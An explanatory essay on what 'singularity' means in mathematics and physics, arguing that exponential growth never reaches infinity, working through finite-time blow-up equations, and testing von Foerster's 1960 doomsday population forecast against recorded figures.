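# What "singularity" means in mathematics and physics, and why exponential forecasts do not contain one

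## How "singularity" became a word about technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that people living before it cannot predict what comes after. Most writers who use the term expect artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence to cause this change. The word was used earlier in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it has no well-defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. In physics, a singularity is the place inside a black hole where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that the curvature of space and time grows without bound, and where the theory can no longer describe what happens.

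By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were using the word to describe the present. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk had written much the same. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred the phrase "the AI exponential".

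An exponential curve has no singularity. Its value is finite on every date, however far ahead, and it never breaks down. Yet people who plot exponentials keep using the word. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon", a reference to black holes, and goes on to describe technological progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve". A smooth exponential has no event horizon either. The history of the borrowed word partly explains why people apply it to a curve without a singularity.

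### Exponential growth in numbers

The growth rate of a quantity, such as the money in an account or the computing power that a dollar buys, is its increase over some period divided by the amount at the start, usually given as a percentage per year. The quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays the same however large the quantity gets, or equivalently, when the doubling time never changes. A quantity that grows exponentially from A₀ with doubling time T reaches A₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t.

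Exponential growth can be slow. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that grows at 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. An economy that grows at 3% doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, corresponds to growth of about 60% a year. Over fifty years that makes 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. All three are equally exponential, though in everyday speech people use "exponential" more loosely to mean "very fast".

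Here is a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year:

| Year | Amount | Added in the past year | Growth rate | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 100% | 3.01 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 100% | 6.02 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 536,870,912 | 100% | 9.03 |

The amount added each year keeps growing, so the curve on an ordinary chart keeps getting steeper, but the growth rate stays constant. In year 1,000 the amount is a 302-digit number, which is still finite.

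The last column is the logarithm of the amount, the power of 10 that gives that number, which is 3 for a thousand and 6 for a million. A chart with a logarithmic scale spaces its vertical axis this way, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Since the logarithm in the table goes up by 0.30 every year, the exponential becomes a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising and the quantity is growing faster than an exponential with its earlier doubling time. If the line is straight, the years differ only in the size of the number.

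A quantity can become infinite on a given date only if its doubling time shrinks to zero by then. Felten adds that even growth faster than any exponential may not become infinite in a finite time.

### A remark in a memoir

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that because of these, humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

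The remark about the singularity is one sentence long. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science and turn to other interests. Ulam put that worry in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but he did not do so for the sentence about the singularity, so it is uncertain which of the two men chose the word. The sentence was already in the draft that Ulam (1957) sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

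Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, meaning that its size grows to infinity from whichever direction z approaches. At an essential singularity, a function has no single limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z) at zero, which grows to infinity as z approaches through the positive numbers and shrinks to zero as z approaches through the negative numbers. Within any distance of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Read technically, the phrase suggests a history with no settled continuation more than a quantity that reaches infinity.

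That may be reading too much into a dinner-table remark, since "essential" is also an ordinary adjective and Ulam gave no equation. One piece of evidence in favour is that on the next page Ulam joked that von Neumann forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". This is the method of extending a function beyond the region where one first defined it, and it cannot carry a function into an essential singularity. (The forecasts themselves had a mixed record. By Ulam's account most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, and the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it never came.)

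Ulam does not mention an exponential in the sentence, and "ever accelerating" fits many curves. For example, a quantity that grows as the square of time accelerates for ever while its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The exponential function does have an essential singularity, but it lies at infinity, not at any finite time.

### Vinge's black hole and Vinge's runaway

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, tied the word to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview cited in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He followed it with a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

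Vinge's column uses the image of a black hole and contains no growth curve. He predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He took from physics the idea of a place nobody can see into. He was thinking partly of his own work as a writer, and said that an author needs a nuclear war in between to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. Physicists had already linked the singularity to failed prediction. The chapter in the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* quotes Stephen Hawking, who wrote that there "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". But a black hole's interior is hidden from outside observers by its event horizon, the boundary from within which no signal can escape. Vinge's image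 conflates this boundary with the centre.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) presented the text that later writers quote most, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA symposium. It predicted that technology would produce entities of greater than human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". On this definition, a singularity is a failure of the forecaster's model. A few sentences earlier, he had described the same change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

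Taken literally, the two descriptions conflict. If progress were exponential, the formula for exponential growth would keep working through the event, and nobody would need to discard it. Vinge had a different mechanism in mind, in which minds smarter than ours would build still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If every round multiplies ability by the same factor and takes less time than the one before, the doubling time falls, and the growth is no longer exponential. "Exponential" in that passage almost certainly has its everyday sense of "explosive".

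Vinge's essay does use an exponential trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, but only to estimate when hardware might match the brain. His account of what happens afterwards rests on the argument about smarter minds. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but the hardware needed to match the brain was very uncertain. At a 1992 workshop he describes, some participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of the brain's power, while others suspected the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years, so the two estimates differ by about 35 years. If the larger gap was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off, and then there might be no singularity.

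In the essay, Vinge also likened the approach of the singularity to the shock that forms in a gas as something accelerates through a critical speed, a comparison later writers have mostly dropped. In the idealised equations, a smooth profile steepens until it becomes a jump, and its slope becomes infinite while the pressure and density stay finite. A mathematician would call that a singularity too, and it arguably suits an abrupt change of regime better than the black hole does.

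Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress when he used the word. But Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

### Kurzweil attaches the word to a chart

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the word popular. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which Time describes as a best seller, defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued for it with charts of exponential trends, from which he derived a date of about 2045.

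Kurzweil connects the word "singularity" to exponential growth when he quotes Ulam's sentence. He leaves out the words about changes in human life and finds two observations in the sentence, acceleration and singularity. He explains the first as the observation that human progress is exponential, meaning that it expands through repeated multiplication by a constant. His definition of exponential growth is correct, but Ulam's sentence contains no claim that progress is exponential.

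Later in the chapter, Kurzweil gives a short history of the word that includes its mathematical meaning. His example is y = 1/x, which exceeds every finite limit as x falls towards zero. When plotted, this curve looks much like an exponential, nearly flat and then nearly vertical. But as x shrinks, 1/x climbs from 10 to 100 over a distance of 0.09 and from 100 to 1,000 over the next 0.009, so infinitely many tenfold rises fit before zero. In an exponential, every tenfold rise takes the same time, which is 3.3 years in the table above.

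Kurzweil described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but immediately acknowledged that mathematically there is no rupture and "the growth rates remain finite". He also made the stronger claim that information technology often shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. On a logarithmic chart, such growth would appear as a line that bends upward, but its value would still be finite on every date.

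Nineteen years later, near the front of *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil conceded that the word was a metaphor and that "exponential growth does not imply infinity". He said he used it because it captures people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence, which is close to what Vinge meant in 1983. Kurzweil's date therefore comes from exponential charts and his reason for calling it a singularity comes from an analogy with black holes, but the analogy does not follow from the charts. Felten, who is sceptical of the whole idea, agrees with Kurzweil that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

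Finite-time blow-up, black holes and exponential growth need separate names. In a finite-time blow-up, the solution of an equation passes every finite value before a definite date, as 1/x does when x falls toward zero. This is the only one of the three in which growth reaches infinity. A black hole has an event horizon, which limits what outsiders can learn, and inside it a curvature singularity, where general relativity fails. Neither the horizon nor the singularity describes how fast anything grows. Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and has a finite value on every date.

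## Finite-time blow-up: growth that reaches infinity on a date

The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its values grow past every bound as x approaches zero, but a function can also have a singularity where it stays finite and stops behaving well in some other way. For example, |x|, the size of x without its sign, equals 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a corner there and so no definite slope.

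In a finite-time blow-up, a quantity grows to infinity as time approaches a finite date. The simplest example is 1/(t* − t), where t* is the blow-up date. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (Polyanin and Shingareva, 2017) includes in its definition that this date does not appear in the equation and is not known in advance. The date follows from a rule for how fast the quantity grows at each size.

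### The equation dA/dt = kA^r

A rule of this kind is a differential equation. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it is increasing at a given moment, in units per year, and k is a positive constant. The growth exponent, r, sets how strongly that speed depends on the present size of A. If r = 0, the speed is the same at every size and A grows in a straight line. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

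Dividing the speed by A gives the growth rate, which is kA^(r−1). When r = 1 this is just k, whatever the size, and the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt). When r is above 1 the growth rate rises as A rises. (The growth rate here is the rate at a single instant. An instantaneous rate of 10% a year adds about 10.5% over a full year, because the increase also grows.)

When r is above 1, a quick way to solve the equation is to track B = 1/A^(r−1), which shrinks as A grows. Calculus gives dB/dt = −(r − 1)A^(−r) × dA/dt. Substituting kA^r for dA/dt cancels the powers of A and leaves dB/dt = −(r − 1)k, which is constant. B therefore falls in a straight line from a positive value and reaches zero on a definite date, when A becomes infinite.

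In terms of the starting size A₀ and the starting growth rate g₀, the solution is

A = A₀(1 − (r − 1)g₀t)^(−1/(r − 1)), with blow-up date t* = 1/((r − 1)g₀).

The starting size affects the date only through the starting growth rate. Here are four cases that all start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year:

| r | First doubling takes | Size halfway to the blow-up date | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
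| 2 | 5.00 years | 2 | year 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.70 years | 1,024 | year 100 |
| 1.01 | 6.91 years | about 10^30 | year 1,000 |
| 1 | 6.93 years | – | never |

The first doubling takes almost the same time with r = 1.01 as with an exponential, but only the r = 1.01 curve has a blow-up date. That date is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. An estimate of r = 1.1 ± 0.05 puts the blow-up anywhere between year 67 and year 200. With r = 1.01, the blow-up comes in year 1,000, but the quantity has already grown by a factor of 10^30 by year 500. No population or economy on Earth could grow that much, so the date has no practical meaning.

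The case r = 2 is the easiest to follow, because the solution is simply 1/(1 − t/10):

| Year | A with r = 2 | Its growth rate | A with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 1.65 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | 2.46 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 2.69 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 10,000% | 2.72 |
| 10 | no value | – | 2.72 |

After one year the two quantities are 1.111 and 1.105, nearly indistinguishable on a chart. Polyanin and Shingareva point out that the growth rate goes to infinity in any blow-up. For this family of equations, the time left before blow-up is always 1 divided by (r − 1) times the current growth rate, so with r = 2 and growth of 20% a year, five years remain.

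The formula still gives values after year 10, such as −10 at year 11, but they do not continue the growth, because no solution that starts at year 0 extends through year 10. A numerical calculation can miss the blow-up. Advancing the r = 2 case one year at a time, by adding 0.1 × A² each year, gives 6.1 at year 10, and the calculation runs on until year 22, when the number is too large for standard computer arithmetic to store. Polyanin and Shingareva describe this behaviour in one common class of numerical methods. In another class, the computed values turn negative before the blow-up date.

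### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

Doubling times give the same result without calculus. Suppose the first doubling takes D years and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, with q below 1. The total time, S = D + qD + q²D + …, is finite. Multiplying every term by q gives the same sum without its first term, so S − qS = D, and S = D/(1 − q).

With D = 5 and q = ½, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, and the total is 10 years, as in the r = 2 case. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, are complete after 9.99 years. For other exponents q = 1/2^(r−1), because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). With r = 1.1 the first doubling takes 6.70 years and each later one is about 7% shorter, which adds up to 100 years. (The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used a sum of this kind in 1985, with D = 2 and q = ½, for computers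 that speed up their own improvement.)

A quantity that blows up must therefore double infinitely many times before the date. This is impossible if the doubling time has a positive minimum, however small. For example, if every doubling takes at least a day, the quantity can double at most 365 times in a year, which multiplies it by at most 2^365, a finite number.

A growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Doubling times can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of feedback in AI research, gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t counts months. This growth is super-exponential, since it eventually overtakes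 every exponential, but the quantity is finite in every month. If the doublings take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the first million take about 14 years, but the total has no upper limit. If they take 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years.

### A test for any growth equation

The power A^r is only one possible rule. Suppose that the speed of growth is some other function of size, dA/dt = f(A). At size A, a small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size to infinity gives

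t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, its value is the blow-up date; otherwise the solution exists for all time, and A is finite at every date. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) traces this test to the mathematician W. F. Osgood in 1898. According to Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, the test works in both directions if f satisfies a mild smoothness condition and is positive at every size from A₀ upwards, since growth would stop at a size where f was zero.

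For f(A) = kA^r, the integral is finite exactly when r is above 1. Some functions grow faster than A but slower than A^r for every r above 1. One is A·log A, where log is the natural logarithm. If dA/dt = A·log A and A starts above 1, the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. The nth doubling therefore takes roughly 1/n years, and these times add up without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

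To solve the equation exactly, let B = log A. Then dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A is the exponential of an exponential. Starting from A = 2.72, A has 65 digits after five years and 9,566 after ten, but it never blows up. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed for information technology.

Squaring the logarithm is enough to make A reach infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A·(log A)², then B = log A satisfies dB/dt = B², which is the r = 2 case again. So B = 1/(t* − t) and A = e^(1/(t* − t)), which reaches infinity at t*. The singularity of A at t* is essential, like that of e^(1/z) at zero, whereas 1/(t* − t) has a pole.

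The following cases come from a longer list in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and show the form of the growth without its constants:

| Speed of growth f(A) | A over time | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A·log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

Blowing up is different from being large. The quantity in the last row starts at 0 and blows up after exactly one year, but about thirty seconds before then it has reached only 13.8. The A·log A curve reaches values thousands of digits long and never blows up.

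The gap between A and A·(log A)² may look too small to matter. Economists already call r = 1 a "knife-edge" case because an exponent drawn at random would almost never equal exactly 1, and A·log A looks like an even narrower case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reasonably replies that this impression depends on assuming a power law. If A counts researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of how many colleagues they have, A·log A follows naturally. The paper still acknowledges that the range between A and A·(log A)² is narrow, and that research which gets harder as it advances could easily push growth out of it.

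A more serious difficulty for forecasters is that the integral runs to infinity, while data always cover a finite range. Suppose that growth follows 0.1 × A² until A reaches 1,000, and that the percentage growth rate then stops rising. Up to that point, which comes less than four days before the blow-up date, every measurement matches the r = 2 case. Afterwards the quantity grows exponentially at 10,000% a year and never blows up. So evidence that r has been above 1 over some range supports a blow-up only if we also assume that the same rule holds at every larger size.

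The test also assumes that growth depends only on the present size. Ichida studies growth that depends on a fading memory of the past. In one example, A's rate of growth is a power, greater than 1, of a running total of its past values, in which older values gradually count for less. A blows up, although it would not grow at all without the memory. If growth instead depends only on the size a fixed time ago, blow-up is impossible, which matters for models of AI systems that take time to build their successors.

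### Changing the scale

Whether growth is linear or exponential can depend on how people choose to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially, and neither description is more correct than the other.

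A blow-up date does not depend on this choice, because when A goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. In the r = 2 case, the base-10 logarithm of A is 0.3 at year 5, 1 at year 9, 2 at year 9.9 and 3 at year 9.99, and it has no value at year 10. The date t* also stays the same under a second logarithm, or under any other rescaling that preserves the order of sizes and goes to infinity whenever A does. An exponential has no such fixed feature, since taking its logarithm gives a straight line.

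The word "unbounded" is essential here. Suppose A is a machine's mean time between failures, and it goes to infinity in June. If we instead measure the share of tasks the machine gets right, the same event is a rise to 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it isn't paradoxical. We learn little about the world from an infinity that disappears on an equally sensible scale.

Changing the time variable also removes a blow-up. Polyanin and Shingareva use this to make such problems manageable for computers, replacing time with a variable in which the quantity grows as an ordinary exponential. In effect, they count doublings instead of years. In the r = 2 case, n doublings take 10 × (1 − 1/2^n) years, which gets closer to 10 as n grows but never reaches it. The blow-up therefore depends on measuring the quantity against calendar time.

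### The infinity marks where the model fails

Physicists are used to theories that produce infinities. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), gives the example of the early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. By the physics of the time, the electrons would radiate energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, and the attraction between the two point particles would become infinite. Physicists took this infinity as a sign that the model was wrong, and quantum theory eventually replaced it.

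*On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, an essay by a polymer physicist, describes a case where the physics missing from a model was already known. The physicist Sam Edwards treated polymer molecules as worms that wiggle at every scale. His theory produced infinities, but they did not worry him because he knew that real polymers are made of atoms and stop wiggling at the atomic scale.

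Hut applies the lesson to technology, arguing that new laws will set in whenever a prediction leads to division by zero. But his example is Moore's law, which is exponential and never leads to division by zero. He is right to warn against extending an exponential too far, but that is a separate argument, because the formula for an exponential doesn't show where it will fail.

Linear aerodynamics falsely predicts infinite pressure changes around a wing at the speed of sound. The theory assumes that a thin wing disturbs the air only slightly, and it ignores effects that aren't proportional to the disturbance. Under that assumption, the air's compressibility multiplies the pressure changes by 1/√(1 − M²), where M, the Mach number, is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The factor is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 2.3 at Mach 0.9 and 7.1 at Mach 0.99, and it is infinite at Mach 1. This is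 called the Prandtl–Glauert singularity, after Ludwig Prandtl, who derived the rule first, and Hermann Glauert, who published it in 1927.

Well before any aircraft reached Mach 1, engineers could see that the infinity was not real. According to Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden measured the pressures on small wing sections in the 1920s at speeds from Mach 0.5 to Mach 1.08. On 14 October 1947, Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1 through the speed of sound. The Mach meter moved from 0.98 to 0.99 to 1.02, paused, then jumped to 1.06, and the flight was smooth.

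The linear rule has lift rising all the way to Mach 1, but real wings can lose lift well before that. In a wind tunnel that Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales built in 1918, the lift of one wing section dropped sharply at 350 miles per hour, less than half the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft is still well below it. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs photographed the shock wave that then forms on top of the wing and the flow breaking away from the surface, which makes lift fall and drag rise sharply. The infinity at Mach 1 is a correct sign that the theory breaks down, but it is misleading about where and how.

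The 2026 results on fluids are a purer case, because the infinity has been proved. The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction, or viscosity. The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity, which smooths out sharp differences in speed. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in finite time under either set. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 20 November that it can under both, even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved it for Euler, and Alpöge and Buckmaster for Navier–Stokes. They used AI heavily in both proofs, which have versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

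The Navier–Stokes proof starts from an approximate flow that repeats itself, each time smaller and faster, and then shows that an exact solution lies close by. In such a flow, each cycle takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, as in the sum D/(1 − q). When the flow shrinks by a factor of k, its speeds rise by a factor of k and the time left falls by a factor of k². The top speed therefore grows like 1/√(t* − t) from cycle to cycle, as in the r = 3 row of the table.

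An earlier proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, also relies on infinitely many stages. Tao (2026) explained in September that the proof adds small ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies them exponentially until they dominate it and can amplify still finer ripples. Growth within each stage is exponential, but the solution blows up because infinitely many stages occur before t*, which requires them to get shorter and shorter.

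No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the equations must leave something out. Kerr and Oliver wrote that if these equations develop singularities, the description of flow at small scales "must be missing essential physics". The Euler equations leave out viscosity, which was an obvious candidate for the missing physics. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* quotes a researcher who said that an Euler singularity would not settle whether Navier–Stokes represents the real world. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, so a blow-up there has to come from their other idealisations. They treat the fluid as continuous, although it consists of molecules, and as incompressible, which is reasonable only at speeds well below that of sound.

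A rough calculation shows that those assumptions would fail, and the equations would stop describing water, before the blow-up. If an eddy in water one centimetre across, moving at one centimetre a second, followed the repeating pattern, it would be some 70 nanometres wide, or a couple of hundred molecules, by the time it reached the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres a second.

The equations remain just as useful for ordinary flows. Before the proofs appeared, Tao (2026) wrote that a blow-up would be intellectually interesting but would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because they already know from experience where those models work.

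Like Mach 1 in the linear theory, a blow-up date in a growth model marks a limit on where the equation can hold. The equation must stop describing the world by that date, but the real failure may come much earlier and look quite different. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. It defends such models on the grounds that they can fit well over a limited range, and that growth near t* is so fast that a short stretch of time can cover an enormous range of sizes. World population, for example, grew for centuries roughly as the equation does with r near 2, and the blow-up date for that growth has already passed.

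## A test of blow-up forecasting: the population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation with a finite-time blow-up to estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on von Foerster's archive, describes Mora and Amiot as his students. Few blow-up forecasts name a date that has since passed, so this one is a useful check on the method.

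The year came from the fit, but the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, so any day from mid-2021 to mid-2032 was consistent with it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the joke was convenient for the story, "but the science doesn't support that at all".

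### A population that helps itself grow

Biologists who model fruit flies in a milk bottle usually assume that crowding slows growth. The flies compete for food, so births minus deaths per fly falls as the population rises, until the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can only compete. They argued that people can also communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population might then deal with hazards better and improve its own living conditions. On this view, more people bring better technology, which supports still more people.

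They used "productivity" to mean births minus deaths per person per year, and assumed that it rises with the population N as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Multiplying by N gives the speed of growth, dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). The growth exponent r is therefore 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k, so the equation always blows up. (Their k is an exponent, unlike the constant k in dA/dt = kA^r.) The solution is

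N = K/τ^k,

where K is another constant and τ is the time left until the blow-up date, which they called doomsday.

The fit used 24 estimates of world population, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. Least squares gave a blow-up date of 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. Since k is almost exactly 1, r is about 2.01, and the curve is close to the simple hyperbola K/τ. The root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between curve and data, was about 7%, which is good for a formula with three constants covering nearly two thousand years. With these constants, each additional billion people raises the yearly growth rate by about 0.56 percentage points.

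### Why the doubling time is half the time left

Suppose that τ years are left, and that τ′ years will be left when the population has become p times as large. Then K/τ′^k = p × K/τ^k, which gives τ′ = τ × p^(−1/k). The wait between the two moments is

τ − τ′ = (1 − p^(−1/k)) × τ,

and this is the paper's equation 8. For a doubling p is 2, and with k = 0.990 the bracket comes to 0.503. The doubling time is thus about half the time left, and exactly half if k = 1. (The paper has 0.445 at this step. That would need a k of about 1.18, so it looks like an arithmetic slip.)

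On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the blow-up date. The curve's doubling time was therefore 34 years in 1960, with 67 years left, five and a half years in 2016, and about five months at the start of 2026.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident about extrapolating this. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years, and noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. But they measured that 4% in years since Christ. On their curve, the population grew about 28-fold from the time of Christ to 1958, which is fewer than five doublings, and it would have to double infinitely many more times to reach the blow-up.

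Limits on human reproduction meant that the curve had to fail long before 2026. It requires the world's population to grow at 4% a year by 2002, about as fast as any country has managed through births alone. From the spring of 2025, the population on the curve doubles in less time than a pregnancy takes. The paper's most famous line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". By the same curve, though, each person still has at least a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the end.

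### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Here is the curve beside rounded United Nations figures, with projections for 2026:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Curve's growth rate | Recorded growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
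| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years there were more people than the curve predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later notes in *Science* that checked the forecast. In 1975 James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was "still ahead of schedule". The curve gave 4.7 billion for 1987, and the world had just passed 5 billion. The curve overtook the population in the mid-1990s. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to doomsday.

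The growth rates diverged much earlier than the totals. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, just as the forecast came out. The curve's growth rate kept rising and by the mid-1970s exceeded the real one. The real population was ahead of the curve by then, and the curve took another twenty years to catch up. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would therefore have judged the forecast to be on track, a decade after real growth had dropped below the curve's rate. Growth rates are noisier than totals, but they were the better test of this forecast.

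A plain exponential that keeps growing at the curve's 1960 rate, about 1.5% a year, gives 5.1 billion people in 2000 and 6.8 billion in 2020. The hyperbola was closer for 2000, when it was 12% too high and the exponential was 18% too low. But it was much further off for 2020, when it gave more than three times the actual population and the exponential was 14% too low.

Growth slowed because women had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by calling for smaller families. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, with families of just over two children. The world has since roughly reached both figures without a central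 controller. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. A study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described in the Chinese outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), puts fertility in 2026 at about 2.2 children per woman or less.

Von Foerster seems not to have expected the blow-up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting on population growth before finite resources limited it. MacEachern is less sure that anyone can know what von Foerster intended, because he never said in public that the paper was tongue-in-cheek.

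In November 1960, within weeks of the forecast's publication, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, described the mechanism it lacked. In a letter that MacEachern found in the archive, she wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### Fitting the curve again

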